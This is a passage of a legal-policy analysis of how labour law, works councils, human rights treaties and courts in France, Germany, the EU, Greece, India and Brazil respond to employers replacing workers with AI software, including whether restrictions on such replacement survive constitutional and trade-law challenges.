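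Because compensation rises with length of service, it gives the least protection to the workers hit hardest by AI. Liu, with more than 15 years' service, could have claimed about 31 months' pay under the Chinese formula if his wage was below the cap. Someone earning 25,000 yuan with only two and a half years' service would have been entitled to five months' pay, which the company would recover by the summer. An employer choosing whom to replace therefore has a reason to start with its newest staff. It may also avoid permanent contracts, since having to pay two years' wages for a dismissal makes hiring riskier.

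Dismissal law does not apply when an employer leaves a post vacant. The clerk's department at Lopesan went from nine people to six. The company dismissed her and one colleague, and a third employee had already taken early retirement. The retired employee had no dismissal to challenge, and neither did anyone who might have been hired to replace him.

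## Halting a rollout until workers are consulted

Staff representatives can go to court before anyone loses a job. Since 2025, French judges have ordered several employers to stop using AI tools until they had consulted their works council, the body employees elect to represent them.

### Where the right comes from

Human rights treaties support consultation, but each of them covers only part of what a works council needs.

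Article 8 of the Covenant protects the right to form and join unions, the unions' freedom to operate, and the right to strike within national law, but it does not mention consultation. Article 13 of the ILO's Termination of Employment Convention requires an employer contemplating dismissals for economic or technological reasons to tell workers' representatives why, how many people are affected and when. The employer must also consult them on ways to avoid the dismissals or soften the effects. But an employer that buys AI software and lets staff numbers fall as people leave is not contemplating dismissals, so Article 13 does not apply.

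Article 29 of the revised European Social Charter has a similar rule for collective redundancies, with redeployment and retraining as examples of what to discuss. Article 21 is broader and covers proposed decisions that could substantially affect workers' interests, particularly those with an important impact on employment. A plan to use AI instead of recruiting could well be such a decision.

Article 27 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees workers information and consultation in good time, but only "in the cases and under the conditions provided for by Union law" and national law. A 2002 EU directive sets most of those conditions and covers decisions likely to substantially change how work is organized. It applies to companies with at least 50 employees or workplaces with at least 20, as each member state chooses. In France, the preamble to the 1946 constitution, which still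 has constitutional force, adds that workers take part through their delegates in setting working conditions and running the company.

### Why Article 27 did not bind a private employer

In 2011 a union in Marseille appointed a representative at the Association de médiation sociale, a private body that employed people on subsidized back-to-work contracts. French law left these people out of the headcount, so the association officially had fewer than 11 employees and did not have to provide them with representation. It asked a court to cancel the appointment.

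In *Association de médiation sociale* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice agreed with the union that the French rule broke the 2002 directive, but a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private employer. The union could not rely on Article 27 either, because the Court held that the article has no full effect until EU or national law makes it more specific, and nothing in its wording forbids leaving a group of workers out of the headcount. The Court said the ban on age discrimination, by contrast, is complete enough for an individual to rely on. Anyone harmed by the breach could only seek damages from the state.

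If a country's law did not require consultation about AI, a works council there could not use Article 27 to halt its employer's rollout. French works councils do not need Article 27, because the Labour Code gives them a right to be consulted.

### The French orders

Under Article L.2312-8 of the Labour Code, companies with at least 50 employees must consult the works council before deciding on certain matters, including "the introduction of new technologies" and measures affecting the size or structure of the workforce.

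In January 2024 a company told its works council that it planned to introduce several AI applications. The council repeatedly asked for a consultation, but management replied that it only had to inform them. The council sued in June, according to the law firm CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA*. Management opened a consultation on 26 September, but employees were already using the tools, and the council went back to court on 19 November. The employer was the insurer MetLife Europe, according to a copy of the order, Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Metlife Europe Designated Activity Company* (2025).

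The company argued that it was only running a pilot. The Nanterre judge disagreed, because all the employees concerned were using the tools at least in part, which made the pilot a first stage of the rollout. On 14 February 2025 the judge suspended use of the tools until the consultation closed. Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), a labour law weekly, reports a penalty of 1,000 euros for each breach and 5,000 euros in provisional damages for the council.

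Later rulings mostly went the same way:

| Court and date | What the employer introduced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Créteil, 15 July 2025 | Writing and transcription tools at a trade-press publisher | Suspended; staff working groups on AI could continue |
| Paris, 2 September 2025 | A generative AI platform and an upgraded HR chatbot at France Télévisions, the public broadcaster | Platform suspended; chatbot allowed |
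| Nanterre, 29 January 2026 | Two skills-management programs at CS Group, a software company | Suspended |
| Paris, 10 February 2026 | Microsoft's Copilot 365, on trial | Consultation not required |
| Paris Court of Appeal, 21 May 2026 | An editorial assistant and rules on using ChatGPT at a specialist media company | Suspended |

Works councils did not have to prove that AI would eliminate any jobs. In the France Télévisions case (*Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025*, 2025), the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris compared the present Labour Code with the text that applied until 2018. The earlier text required consultation only on important projects likely to affect matters such as jobs, pay or training. The present text has no such condition, so the judge thought it was enough that the technology might affect workers' situation. The council had cited a study predicting job cuts in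 broadcasting. The judge accepted that the effect on jobs was not precisely known but still ordered the consultation.

The Court of Appeal, the most authoritative of these courts, also read "new technologies" broadly. According to the law firm Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026), a technology can be new to a company even if it is common elsewhere, and it made no difference that some employees had already used AI on their own initiative.

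Human rights texts played almost no part in these rulings. The Paris judge interpreted the Labour Code in light of the 2002 directive and did not mention Article 27 or the 1946 preamble. The judge in the CS Group case relied on French legislation alone. Marciniak argues that Article 27 and the nearby articles on bargaining and working conditions give a basis for asking whether AI deployment is a unilateral decision or a negotiated one. That fairly describes their purpose, but French works councils have won cases without relying on them.

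### Hamburg and ChatGPT

Germany's works councils have a stronger right over fewer subjects. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer cannot act on those subjects without the council's agreement or a conciliation committee's decision.

The works council of a medical technology manufacturer asked the Hamburg labour court for a temporary injunction banning ChatGPT and similar tools, and for the removal of the company's AI guidance from its intranet. Fingerle and Schubert (2024) report that staff could use the tools voluntarily, through private accounts and at their own expense. The court refused on 16 January 2024, finding that the council's rights over rules of conduct, monitoring technology and health protection did not apply. Bird & Bird explain that the court saw no risk of surveillance when employees used the tool voluntarily and only through a browser.

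The ruling would probably not protect an employer that supplied company accounts and could see what staff typed into them. But the council's veto would then rest on the monitoring, so that veto would not cover an AI system that did the clerks' work without recording anything about them.

German law deals with job losses under separate rules. If a company introduces fundamentally new working methods or makes large cuts, the works council can usually force it to accept a social plan, which typically sets severance pay. The conciliation committee can impose the plan if the two sides disagree, but it cannot forbid the change.

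### What the AI Act requires employers to tell workers

Article 26(7) of the EU's AI Act requires an employer to inform, but not consult, workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk AI system on them at work. Software that only does a clerk's work is not normally high-risk, so the Act may not require an employer to inform the workers whom the software will replace.

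A guide from the French union federation Solidaires gives the original start date for the AI Act's high-risk rules, 2 August 2026. EU legislators have since agreed to postpone the rules for employment systems to 2 December 2027. The Act leaves states free to give workers stronger protection, so it does not weaken the French right to consultation.

### How a works council would proceed

A French works council that hears about an AI project would go through roughly these steps:

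1. It asks for a consultation and for written information. Logeais (2026), in *Introduction de l'IA*, suggests starting with which posts are affected, for which tasks and how often. An employer that cannot answer has often not defined the project yet.
2. It has one month to give its opinion once it has the information, or two if it appoints an expert. If it gives none, the law counts its silence as a negative opinion and the employer can go ahead.
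3. If documents are missing, it asks a judge to order the employer to produce them. It must do this before the deadline, and the request does not stop the clock, though the judge can extend the time if the information was particularly hard to get.
4. If the employer refuses to consult or starts early, it asks the urgent-applications judge to suspend the project. The judge's power to do so is well established. The Paris judge cited the Cour de cassation's *Soc. 27 nov. 2024, n° 23-13.806* (2024), about reorganizations at a group of care providers.
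5. It gives its opinion. The employer must reply with reasons and may then introduce the tool unchanged.

The MetLife case shows why the deadline in step 2 matters. The company argued that the two months had run out. The judge rejected this because the consultation was still open when the works council sued, though only about a week was left.

### Weak points

A works council can act only on projects it knows about. At RATP, the Paris public transport operator, the managers' union CFE-CGC filed a formal alert on 30 September 2026, complaining that management had not consulted staff representatives on AI (Redon, *IA à la RATP*, ActuIA, 2026). The union's president, Fabien Renaud, told Redon that there had been meetings and a day of AI demonstrations, but no formal discussion of the company's plans. He could not say which jobs AI was changing most, because nobody had given the union an overview.

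Employers can also keep a project at the trial stage. Judges require consultation for tests that begin to introduce a tool, but not for tests that help a company choose one. A Paris judge made this distinction as early as January 2024, in a case about a platform that recorded how long employees spent on each task. The number of people involved seems to matter a good deal. CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important* notes that consultation would have been premature in the Copilot case because the company was still experimenting.

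The exception for upgrades is probably the most serious weakness. France Télévisions consulted its works council on the first version of its HR chatbot in 2022. In 2025 it rebuilt the chatbot around a large language model, and the judge ruled that this was not a new technology, partly because the council had not shown, or even precisely alleged, any added function likely to affect staff. AI products now improve mainly through new versions of the same product. An employer could consult on a modest assistant this year and receive an update two years later that can do most of a department's work.

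In the CS Group ruling, *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026), the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre accepted that the old software had already used AI and that the new programs did not do substantially more. It still required a consultation, because two business units had used the old software while everyone would use the new programs, and their data would feed into annual appraisals. A council challenging an upgrade should therefore focus on how the employer's use of the software will change.

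Councils can also have difficulty appointing an expert to explain a technical project. A ruling reported in Numeum's *Lettre Social Juin 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the French technology industry association, holds that the use of AI does not automatically justify appointing one. Councils have even less scope to delay small layoffs. In the Cour de cassation's *Arrêt du 8 juillet 2026* (2026), which did not involve AI, the online media company Konbini planned to dismiss nine people, including a quarter of its journalists. The council voted to appoint an expert to study the effect on the remaining staff, and the company challenged the vote. A lower court gave the council 18 more days, but the Cour de cassation overturned the extension, ruling that in dismissals of fewer than ten people such a dispute does not pause the one-month consultation period. An employer that replaced nine people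 with AI could rely on this ruling, although the council could still demand a separate consultation on the technology.

Despax (2026), in *Consultation du CSE sur l'IA*, suggests using AI's environmental impact to open a consultation that management has refused. This looks weak because the Labour Code requires consultation on the environmental consequences of measures already on its list, so the council would still have to show that the AI project is one of them.

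### What the delay is worth

CS Group's works council asked for a consultation on 17 September 2025 and obtained its order on 29 January 2026, about four and a half months later. The company had put the programs on hold while it waited for the decision. A consultation begun in September would have taken one or two months, so refusing it delayed the company longer than consulting would have.

Suppose an insurer wants software to replace 40 claims handlers, who each cost 4,500 euros a month. The software would save 180,000 euros a month before its own cost. If the works council demands retraining and other posts for the 40 people, at 5,000 euros each, that would cost 200,000 euros.

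| What the insurer does | Delay | Savings lost |
|---|---|---|
| Consults while it is still choosing the software | None | None |
| Consults, with an expert, when the software is ready | 2 months | 360,000 euros |
| Refuses, loses in court as CS Group did, then consults | About 6.5 months | About 1.2 million euros |

The council's demand is worth accepting for the employer in the second and third cases if doing so brings the council's opinion early, but not in the first. The council's bargaining power therefore depends largely on poor planning by employers, which will become less common as more companies learn the rule from these cases.

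The penalties add little deterrence. CS Group faced at most 45,000 euros for failing to open the consultation and another 45,000 for failing to suspend the programs. The insurer would save more than that in three weeks. France Télévisions' works council asked for 10,000 euros in damages and got nothing, because the company had informed it and had a serious argument that it did not need to do more.

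A council that gives its opinion may also get little in return. The works council of France 3's regional network (CSE du Réseau France 3) gave its opinion in January 2026 on an AI-era "production assistant" for the control rooms. In May, it complained in its *Résolution des élus CSE réseau France 3* (2026) that management's replies were mostly statements of principle without precise commitments. Binding terms on redeployment have to come from a collective agreement. Semaine sociale Lamy recommends using the negotiations on workforce planning to reach an agreement that lists the jobs at risk and organizes training for other work. The employer has to negotiate but does not have to agree.

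Consultation can cover people whom dismissal law misses because they were never hired. A French works council could demand to be consulted on a decision to stop recruiting junior staff because AI does their work, since that decision arguably changes the structure of the workforce. But the council answers to existing employees, and the applicants who would have filled the junior posts have no vote. If management offers to protect current staff in exchange for leaving those posts empty, the council has a strong incentive to accept.

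## Whether a law against replacing workers survives the employer's challenge

Works councils and dismissal law do not reliably protect posts that nobody has filled yet, so a legislature might restrict replacement itself. It could ban machines from certain tasks, require a person in certain posts, or make employers ask permission before cutting staff. Employers would then claim that the state had violated their rights.

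### What employers can invoke

An employer's best argument is usually freedom of enterprise. The Covenant doesn't include this freedom, so an employer has to rely on national or regional law. Article 16 of the EU Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business, and Article 19(1)(g) of India's constitution gives citizens the right to carry on any trade or business. Brazil's constitution also protects free enterprise, but none of these freedoms is absolute.

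The right to property gives the employer a weaker argument. A law that stops an insurer from using software it has licensed restricts the use of property without taking it away. The European Court of Human Rights gives governments wide discretion over such measures, as it did over pay cuts in *Koufaki*. The argument is stronger if the law forces an owner to lose money. In *Hutten-Czapska v. Poland* (2006), the Court found a violation because rent ceilings were too low to cover landlords' maintenance costs.

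In the European Union, companies also have the right to set up and to sell services in other member states. Oxford Law Blogs' *Can Governments Control Mass Layoffs by Employers?* (2018) discusses two cases, *Viking* and *Laval*, in which these rights conflicted with unions' right to take collective action. A company with no cross-border link cannot normally rely on free movement, and the Charter binds states only when they are implementing EU law. A family firm in Athens might therefore have no EU claim against a Greek law that a French multinational could successfully challenge.

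### The right to benefit from science

Employers could also invoke Article 15 of the Covenant, which protects everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25 on science and economic, social and cultural rights* (2020) counts industrial and information technology among those applications. A ban on AI in call centres would therefore limit a Covenant right.

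But this right belongs to everyone, and the core obligation is to ensure access to applications that are critical to health and other Covenant rights. On that reading, a company that wants to save on wages has a weak claim. Patients would have a much stronger claim against a law that kept an AI diagnostic tool out of rural clinics to protect radiographers' jobs.

The same general comment is also the UN Committee's clearest guidance on jobs lost to technology. The Committee wrote that AI could bring enormous productivity gains, but that new technologies might also deepen inequality by increasing unemployment. It told states to spread the benefits and reduce the risks. It asked for policies that provide and encourage vocational training and other routes into work for people vulnerable to temporary or long-term job loss. The Committee did not suggest restricting a technology to save jobs.

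A government could still find some support in the Committee's comments on precaution. The Committee says states should act against unacceptable harm even without full scientific certainty, and it includes harm "imposed without adequate consideration of the human rights of those affected". It also gives states more room to restrict the use of a technology than to restrict research. However, the Committee was mainly concerned with health and the environment, and a court would need some persuading that the principle covers unemployment.

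### How a court weighs the restriction

Article 4 of the Covenant (UN General Assembly, 1966) lets a state limit Covenant rights only by law, only in ways compatible with the nature of the right, and "solely for the purpose of promoting the general welfare in a democratic society". In General Comment 25, the UN Committee inferred from this that a limitation must also respect the minimum core of the right and be proportionate. To be proportionate, it must be the least restrictive of the measures reasonably capable of achieving the aim, and its burden must not outweigh its benefit. Article 4 protects only Covenant rights, but courts that apply the EU Charter or a national constitution ask very similar questions.

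Suppose that, to save 20,000 jobs, a country bans AI from answering customers' calls. A statute would satisfy the first condition, though a ministerial circular might not. The ban serves the general welfare by protecting employment, unless its real purpose is to shield a domestic telephone company from a foreign rival. An exception for emergency and medical lines would protect the minimum core.

The ban would be hard to defend as the least restrictive measure. If an agent costs 30,000 a year and the AI replacing that agent costs 6,000, the ban costs employers 480 million a year. Paying all 20,000 agents a full year's wages while they retrain, plus 10,000 each for the courses, would cost 800 million once. After 20 months the ban would have cost more, and its cost would continue indefinitely.

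The government's best reply is that retraining is not reasonably capable of keeping the agents employed if AI is also taking over the work they would move into. The case for a ban therefore gets stronger as AI takes over more of that work, and the same law could fail in 2027 and survive a few years later. The result also depends on the law's stated aim. A government that defends a ban as a way of protecting incomes will probably lose, because benefits can replace an income without restricting employers. It should instead defend the ban as a way of keeping people in work.

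### The Greek veto

Under a 1983 Greek law, if an employer and its workers could not agree on collective redundancies, the labour minister could block some or all of the dismissals after considering the labour market, the company's situation and the interests of the national economy.

In March 2013, after a slump in construction, the cement maker AGET Iraklis decided to close its 236-worker plant in Chalkida and move production to its other two plants. The union did not attend the consultation meetings, and in April the minister refused permission. The company, 89 per cent owned by the French group Lafarge, challenged the refusal, and Greece's Council of State referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

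In *AGET Iraklis* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted in principle that a state may veto collective redundancies. The relevant EU directive regulates consultation and notice, but leaves each state to decide when an employer may dismiss workers. The court reasoned that a veto that protects workers does not destroy the freedom to conduct a business, because it only sets a framework for redundancies without ruling them out. It also cited workers' Charter right to protection against unjustified dismissal, and saw no milder measure that would protect them equally well.

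The Greek law failed because of its three criteria. One was the interests of the national economy, a purely economic aim that cannot justify a restriction on free movement. The other two were legitimate in principle but so general that employers could not know when the minister might refuse, and courts could not properly review a refusal. Greece's unemployment rate of nearly 27 per cent made no difference, since the treaties contain no exception for an economic crisis. A government that reacted to a sudden wave of AI redundancies with a similarly vague emergency law would lose for the same reason.

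The judgment makes a complete ban on AI redundancies very hard to defend. The judges also said that an employer's freedom includes choosing to cut staff because of new working arrangements "unconnected with its level of activity". That describes an insurer that automates its claims department while its business is growing.

*Freedom to conduct a business and EU labour law* calls the ruling "irretrievably bourgeois", but concedes that it softened the position of the Advocate General who advised the Court. The criticism is fair about the outcome, since Greece replaced the veto with a check on procedure in 2017. But under the judgment, a state can still enact a better-drafted veto.

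In 2001 the French parliament narrowed the definition of economic dismissal so that employers could rely on technological change only if it threatened the company's survival. The Constitutional Council struck the definition down in January 2002. It accepted that parliament was pursuing the right to employment in the 1946 preamble, but objected that companies could not reorganize early to avoid larger cuts later, and found the harm to freedom of enterprise clearly excessive. An insurer whose rivals had all adopted AI could make the same argument against a similar law today.

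### Two Indian permission rules

Since 1976, large Indian factories have needed the government's permission to close or to dismiss workers for reasons other than misconduct (retrenchment). Employers challenged both rules, and the courts struck down one and upheld the other.

The Supreme Court of India's *Excel Wear Etc vs Union Of India & Ors* (1978) concerned a Bombay garment exporter with about 400 workers. The company said strikes and violence had made it almost impossible to carry on, but the union disputed this. In May 1977 the company asked the state of Maharashtra for permission to close, and in August the state refused because closure would be "prejudicial to public interest".

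The Court held that the right to close a business is part of the right to carry one on, although the state may restrict it. It found this restriction unreasonable because officials could refuse permission to close even if the employer's reasons were true and adequate, and so make an owner bear losses year after year. Officials did not have to give reasons for their decision, and the company could not appeal or ask for a review. The judges compared this with the minimum wage, reasoning that an employer who cannot afford it has to leave the business, but the state cannot order him to pay it and also forbid him to leave.

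In *Workmen of Meenakshi Mills Ltd v Meenakshi Mills Ltd* (1992), the Supreme Court of India upheld the rule on retrenchment, which required the government to hold an enquiry, hear both sides and give reasons for its decision. The government could allow some of the dismissals and refuse the rest. Employers objected that officials who considered workers' interests would never allow a retrenchment, since every retrenchment harms those interests. The Court answered that officials had to check the employer's facts and decide whether and to what extent the dismissals were necessary.

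The right to work also helped the government in *Meenakshi Mills*, because the Court presumed that a restriction promoting one of the constitution's Directive Principles is reasonable. An unemployed person cannot enforce that right in court, but a government can rely on it to defend a statute against an employer's challenge. The right is likely to help governments defend such laws elsewhere too, since a court can uphold a protective law much more easily than it can order a government to pass one.

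Parliament later rewrote the closure rule to require an enquiry and reasons, and the Court upheld the new version in 2002. If the government does not answer within 60 days, the employer has permission by default. A biscuit maker won on that ground in *Harinagar Sugar Mills* because, as IndiaLaw LLP explains, only the labour minister could decide the application. The application is dated 28 August 2019 (Supreme Court of India, 2025), so the employer waited almost six years for a court to confirm that it had permission. According to Verdictum's *Article 19(1)(g) Includes Right To Shut Down A Business*, the judges repeated that the right to close is subject to reasonable restrictions.

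The permission rules are now in India's Industrial Relations Code, in force since 21 November 2025. It raised the threshold from 100 workers to 300, and state governments may raise it further. Employers must also give three months' notice and pay 15 days' wages per retrenched worker into a reskilling fund. But the permission rules apply only to factories, mines and plantations. A call-centre company with 50,000 employees can replace them with AI without permission, although call-centre jobs are the most exposed to it.

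### Packers and petrol pumps in Brazil

Some Brazilian laws have tried to preserve particular jobs. The state of Rio de Janeiro and the city of Pelotas, among others, required supermarkets to provide staff to pack customers' shopping. The Supreme Federal Court struck down the Rio law in 2017 and the Pelotas law in 2018, and in the second case ruled that all such packing requirements violate the principle of free enterprise.

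Justice Barroso, who wrote the leading opinion in 2017, thought that a packer was a convenience for customers and did little to protect them as consumers. In 2018 Justice Luiz Fux added that shops would pass the cost of packers on in their prices. Barroso's later statement in the Supremo Tribunal Federal's automation case, that protection cannot limit technological progress, would also make a law reserving customer service for humans harder to defend.

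Brazil's Law 9,956, a federal statute of January 2000, bans self-service fuel pumps nationwide. It fines both the filling station and its distributor, and a station that keeps breaking the law can be shut. The ban protects the jobs of roughly half a million attendants. It was still in force at the end of 2025, despite several bills to relax it, including one introduced in the Senate in 2023.

The packer laws were local and made shops offer a service, whereas the fuel law is national and forbids a type of equipment, and these differences could matter in court. Supporters of the fuel law can also point to the danger of fire and to customers' exposure to benzene, a carcinogen in petrol. Benzene is also an argument against the ban, which exposes attendants to the fumes all day. Still, a safety reason gives judges something besides jobs to weigh against free enterprise. Legislators could give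 a similar reason for keeping a human driver in a lorry or a clinician in a hospital, but they would struggle to give one for keeping a clerk in an accounts department.

### Trade rules

Even if national courts upheld the law, another government could still challenge it at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The law professor Tsai-fang Chen argues in *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO* (2025) that WTO rules leave states too little room to protect workers from AI.

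The main obstacle to such a law is the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), under which each country lists the service sectors it opens to foreign suppliers. In a dispute over American restrictions on online gambling, a WTO panel held that a country that opens a sector opens it to every means of delivery, including the internet. A country that opened its call-centre market in the 1990s may therefore have opened it to foreign suppliers that use AI.

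Chen's example is a "human-first" rule under which people must handle all customer calls, with AI only assisting them. A country whose companies sell fully automated systems could complain that the rule favours other countries' assistive systems. The complaint would depend on whether automated and assistive systems are "like" services, which WTO panels judge mainly by whether they compete. That makes the rule awkward to defend, since the state passed it because AI competes with human agents.

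GATS also has no emergency safeguard against a sudden surge in imported services. The rules on goods have one, but it applies product by product and requires serious injury to an industry. Job losses alone may not be enough, because a company that automates can cut staff while its output and profits grow.

Chen reports that other scholars think GATS is flexible enough, because states can refuse to open sensitive sectors, regulate in other ways, or use the general exceptions. Chen doubts that any exception clearly covers job losses. One possibility is the public order exception, which requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. Mass unemployment might meet that standard, but a fall in junior hiring probably would not.

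Trade law is nonetheless a smaller obstacle than constitutional law. Only governments can bring WTO complaints, so an employer cannot use these rules directly. The WTO's appeal body has had no members since 2020, so a losing state can block a ruling by appealing it. Most importantly, a duty to retrain people before dismissing them applies wherever the software comes from, so other countries would have little ground for a complaint.

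### Drafting a restriction that lasts

The Netherlands has the kind of rule that these judgments favour. Dutch employers have needed official permission for most dismissals since 1945, and today the employee insurance agency, the UWV, decides on dismissals for business reasons. It checks whether the posts will disappear for at least 26 weeks and whether the employer could move the worker to another suitable post within a reasonable time, with training if necessary. Both are questions of fact that an employer can prepare for and a judge can review.

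A legislature that wanted to slow AI redundancies could build on this model with clear criteria, a time limit and a link to redeployment. The authority could refuse permission only if the employer had a vacancy that the worker could fill after, say, six months' training. It would have to hear both sides and give reasons within 60 days, or the employer would get permission automatically. A refusal would last at most a year, and a company could appeal or show that it was making losses. The statute should name protecting workers, and not the national economy, as its purpose.

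Suppose that under this law an insurer wants to replace 100 clerks who cost 4,000 a month each, and the authority refuses permission for 30 of them after 60 days. The other 70 leave after two months. In the first year the insurer saves 2.8 million instead of 4.8 million, before paying for the software and the training, and the refusal expires two months into the second year. A court could hardly say this abolishes the insurer's freedom to run its business. The insurer might still argue that generous severance would be less restrictive, but severance would not keep the clerks in work.

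The same example shows how little such a law would restrict. If the insurer has no vacancies, the authority has to allow it to dismiss all 100 clerks. The law also does nothing for people whom the insurer never hires. To protect them, a legislature would have to prescribe how many people a company employs or which tasks it must leave to people, as Rio and Pelotas did with the packers. Courts are much more likely to strike down a law of that kind.

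## Whether courts are competent to decide such cases

Many lawyers think judges should not decide questions such as how fast an economy adopts AI, whether a union is asking them to slow adoption or an employer is asking them to strike down a law that slows it. They argue that these decisions have too many side effects, that judges know too little, and that elected politicians should make them.

### An order that shifts everything else

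The Harvard law professor Lon Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, gave the classic account of the side effects of court decisions. He argued that people affected by a decision take part in it by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments, and that this breaks down in disputes he called polycentric, or many-centred. In his example, a Mrs Timken left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares" without saying which museum should get what. Whether a museum wants the Cézanne depends on whether it also gets the Renoir, so nobody can argue sensibly about one painting at a time. He compared such a dispute to a spider's web, where pulling one strand changes the tension in all the others, and pulling twice as hard does not simply double the changes.

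Fuller's essay, first circulated in 1957 when central planning was a serious rival to markets, also gives the example of a socialist state that asks its courts to set all wages and prices. An order to slow AI in one sector comes close to that. Suppose a union persuades a court that banks may replace no more than 2,000 of their 20,000 call-centre staff with AI each year. The banks had planned to replace 8,000 in the first year and save 24,000 per post, so the order costs them 144 million a year. They might raise fees, close branches or send the calls to a contractor the order does not cover. If the judge extends the order to contractors, it also applies to firms that answer calls for airlines and hospitals. An online bank that never had a call centre gains customers. Tightening the limit to 1,000 might not save another 1,000 jobs, because some banks would then move all their call-centre work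 abroad.

Only the union and the banks are in the courtroom. The borrowers, the branch staff and the contractor's employees have no chance to argue, and most of them don't yet know the case affects them. This makes Fuller's objection stronger than a general complaint that economics is difficult.

Jeff King, a legal scholar at University College London, replied in *The Pervasiveness of Polycentricity* (2008) that courts decide polycentric disputes all the time. A ruling on one company's tax bill can change public revenue and the behaviour of thousands of other companies, yet nobody proposes taking tax cases away from judges. Fuller himself accepted that almost every dispute has some polycentric elements and that the question is one of degree. When the Hangzhou court ruled for Zhou, it changed the calculations of every local employer thinking of replacing staff with AI. But the judges did not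 have to work out those effects to decide whether one company had met the conditions of the Labour Contract Law.

Fuller's argument therefore rules out the order in the banking example, but it is only a weak objection to a claim that the government has no employment strategy, because the government would still choose the strategy. South Africa's ruling on the grant for unemployed adults contains orders of both kinds. Accepting applications at the agency's offices affects little else. Raising the grant, however, could use up money meant for other benefits, and nobody in court spoke for the people who would lose that money.

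Fuller thought that negotiation often suits polycentric problems better than a trial. In the story of the paintings, the lawyer for one of the museums told the judge that the two museums were good friends and would work it out. A court can make people negotiate without choosing the outcome, which is roughly what the French judges did when they suspended AI tools until employers had consulted their works councils.

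### Paragraph 22

In paragraph 22 of his opinion in the Supremo Tribunal Federal's automation judgment, Justice Barroso explained why he would neither set Congress a deadline nor write temporary rules. He wrote that regulating automation requires a delicate balance between protecting workers and encouraging technology, and that judges may not be the best-qualified arbiters of highly complex technical questions because they lack information or specific knowledge. He added that the risk of "unforeseeable and undesirable" systemic effects may call for caution and deference.

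Barroso had used almost the same sentences in an essay of about 2009, where his main example was judges who ordered the state to pay for particular medicines. They fit that example much better, because a judge who orders a hospital to buy a drug needs to know whether it works and what else the money would have bought, while a judge can set Congress a deadline for passing a law without knowing either. Paragraph 22 therefore gives a good reason for not writing the rules but a poor one for leaving out the deadline. Barroso eventually accepted a deadline, although the published judgment that sets it still contains his sentence declining to do so.

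He also ignored his own advice when he ruled out limits on technological progress, because that conclusion, too, depends on a prediction about complex economic effects. If judges know too little to design limits on AI, they also know too little to rule out in advance every limit a legislature might design. Deference would therefore probably work against employers who ask a court to strike down such a law.

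Judges deal with technology much better when the evidence concerns one workplace and the other side can challenge it. The judge in Las Palmas could see that the hotel company's expert had no data of his own without needing to know how the company's bot worked.

### Where the 50 per cent came from

Barroso's worry about judges and forecasts looks justified by his own use of them. The claim that Brazil could lose half its jobs comes from the consultancy McKinsey. According to the footnotes in the vote he first filed at the Supremo Tribunal Federal, he took it from a 2018 ILO report that mentioned McKinsey's analysis. The Prosecutor-General had cited a 2017 study with the same figure. Both written versions put the loss at "up to" 50 per cent. At the hearing, Barroso summarized the Prosecutor-General's case as being that about 50 per cent of jobs would disappear, and soon afterwards he referred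 to studies that put the loss well above that. Later in the hearing he said that mass unemployment might never come.

Another figure looks like a misreading. Barroso, citing the World Economic Forum's 2020 report on the future of jobs, wrote that the automation of tasks in Brazil had accelerated by 68 per cent in response to Covid-19. The report's country pages give the share of surveyed companies that planned to speed up automation, and the 68 per cent is almost certainly that share.

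Barroso's material was also old. His footnotes show that he consulted his online sources, including news stories about whether ChatGPT would take people's jobs, in May 2023, and he did not update them before voting in September 2025. The judgment's case history lists written statements and oral arguments but no public hearing with economists, although the law on these cases allows one.

These weaknesses did no harm in a case about a missing law, but they would have mattered greatly if the justices had written temporary rules based on the forecasts. One of Barroso's sources, a 2020 OECD study, found that the risk of automation generally falls as skill level rises. Rules based on that finding would have given graduates the least protection, although many of the American occupations where junior employment has since fallen employ large numbers of graduates.

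Barroso was right, then, that judges should not write the rules. Members of Congress read the same consultants' reports as judges and are no better at forecasting, but Congress can hire researchers, hear from everyone with an interest and amend a mistake the following year.

### Budgets belong to elected bodies

Michael Dennis and David Stewart, lawyers at the US State Department, argued against letting judges decide these matters in the *American Journal of International Law* in 2004, when governments were discussing whether to allow complaints under the Covenant. They said the Covenant's drafters had deliberately left out a complaints procedure, its standards were too open-ended to decide cases by, and a body ruling on complaints would end up second-guessing how states divide their budgets.

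The objection is especially strong for AI. A government deciding how hard to promote the technology has to weigh cheaper services, investment, tax revenue and existing jobs against one another. Reasonable people disagree about these choices, and voters can remove a government that chooses badly but not a judge. The Covenant's "opportunity to gain his living by work" does not help a judge make these choices. A court that used those words to limit how fast AI is deployed would be making industrial policy.

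The objection is weaker when a court only orders the legislature to pass a law. Justice Dino reasoned that the 1988 Brazilian constitution had already settled whether to have a law on automation, leaving Congress to decide only what the law should contain. He told his colleagues that, under the constitution, Congress and not the court should debate what a highly automated society should look like. This reasoning is a good defence of setting Congress a deadline, though it does not justify a court filling in the details of the law. Even for the deadline, it relies on a constitution adopted before about half of today's Brazilians were born.

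At the international level, the reply is that complaints can be brought only against states that have joined the Optional Protocol. The United States, for which Dennis and Stewart worked, has not joined.

Defenders of social rights also argue that courts should help people whom elections serve badly. This is convincing for casual workers and for young people who have never had a job, since they are rarely organized. It is much less convincing for bank clerks and accountants, who vote, belong to unions and know how to lobby. If AI displaces millions of middle-class workers, they will be among the groups best placed to win protection through politics, so the case for judicial help would be strongest for people who were never hired.

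### When judges should defer

In *Judging Social Rights* (2012), King turned these objections into a guide for judges. He identified four reasons for restraint: democratic legitimacy, polycentricity, expertise, and the government's need for flexibility. He thought none of them should keep a whole category of cases out of court. In his view, judges should weigh each one in the case at hand and, where they count heavily, move in small steps by deciding narrow points and leaving the government room to adjust.

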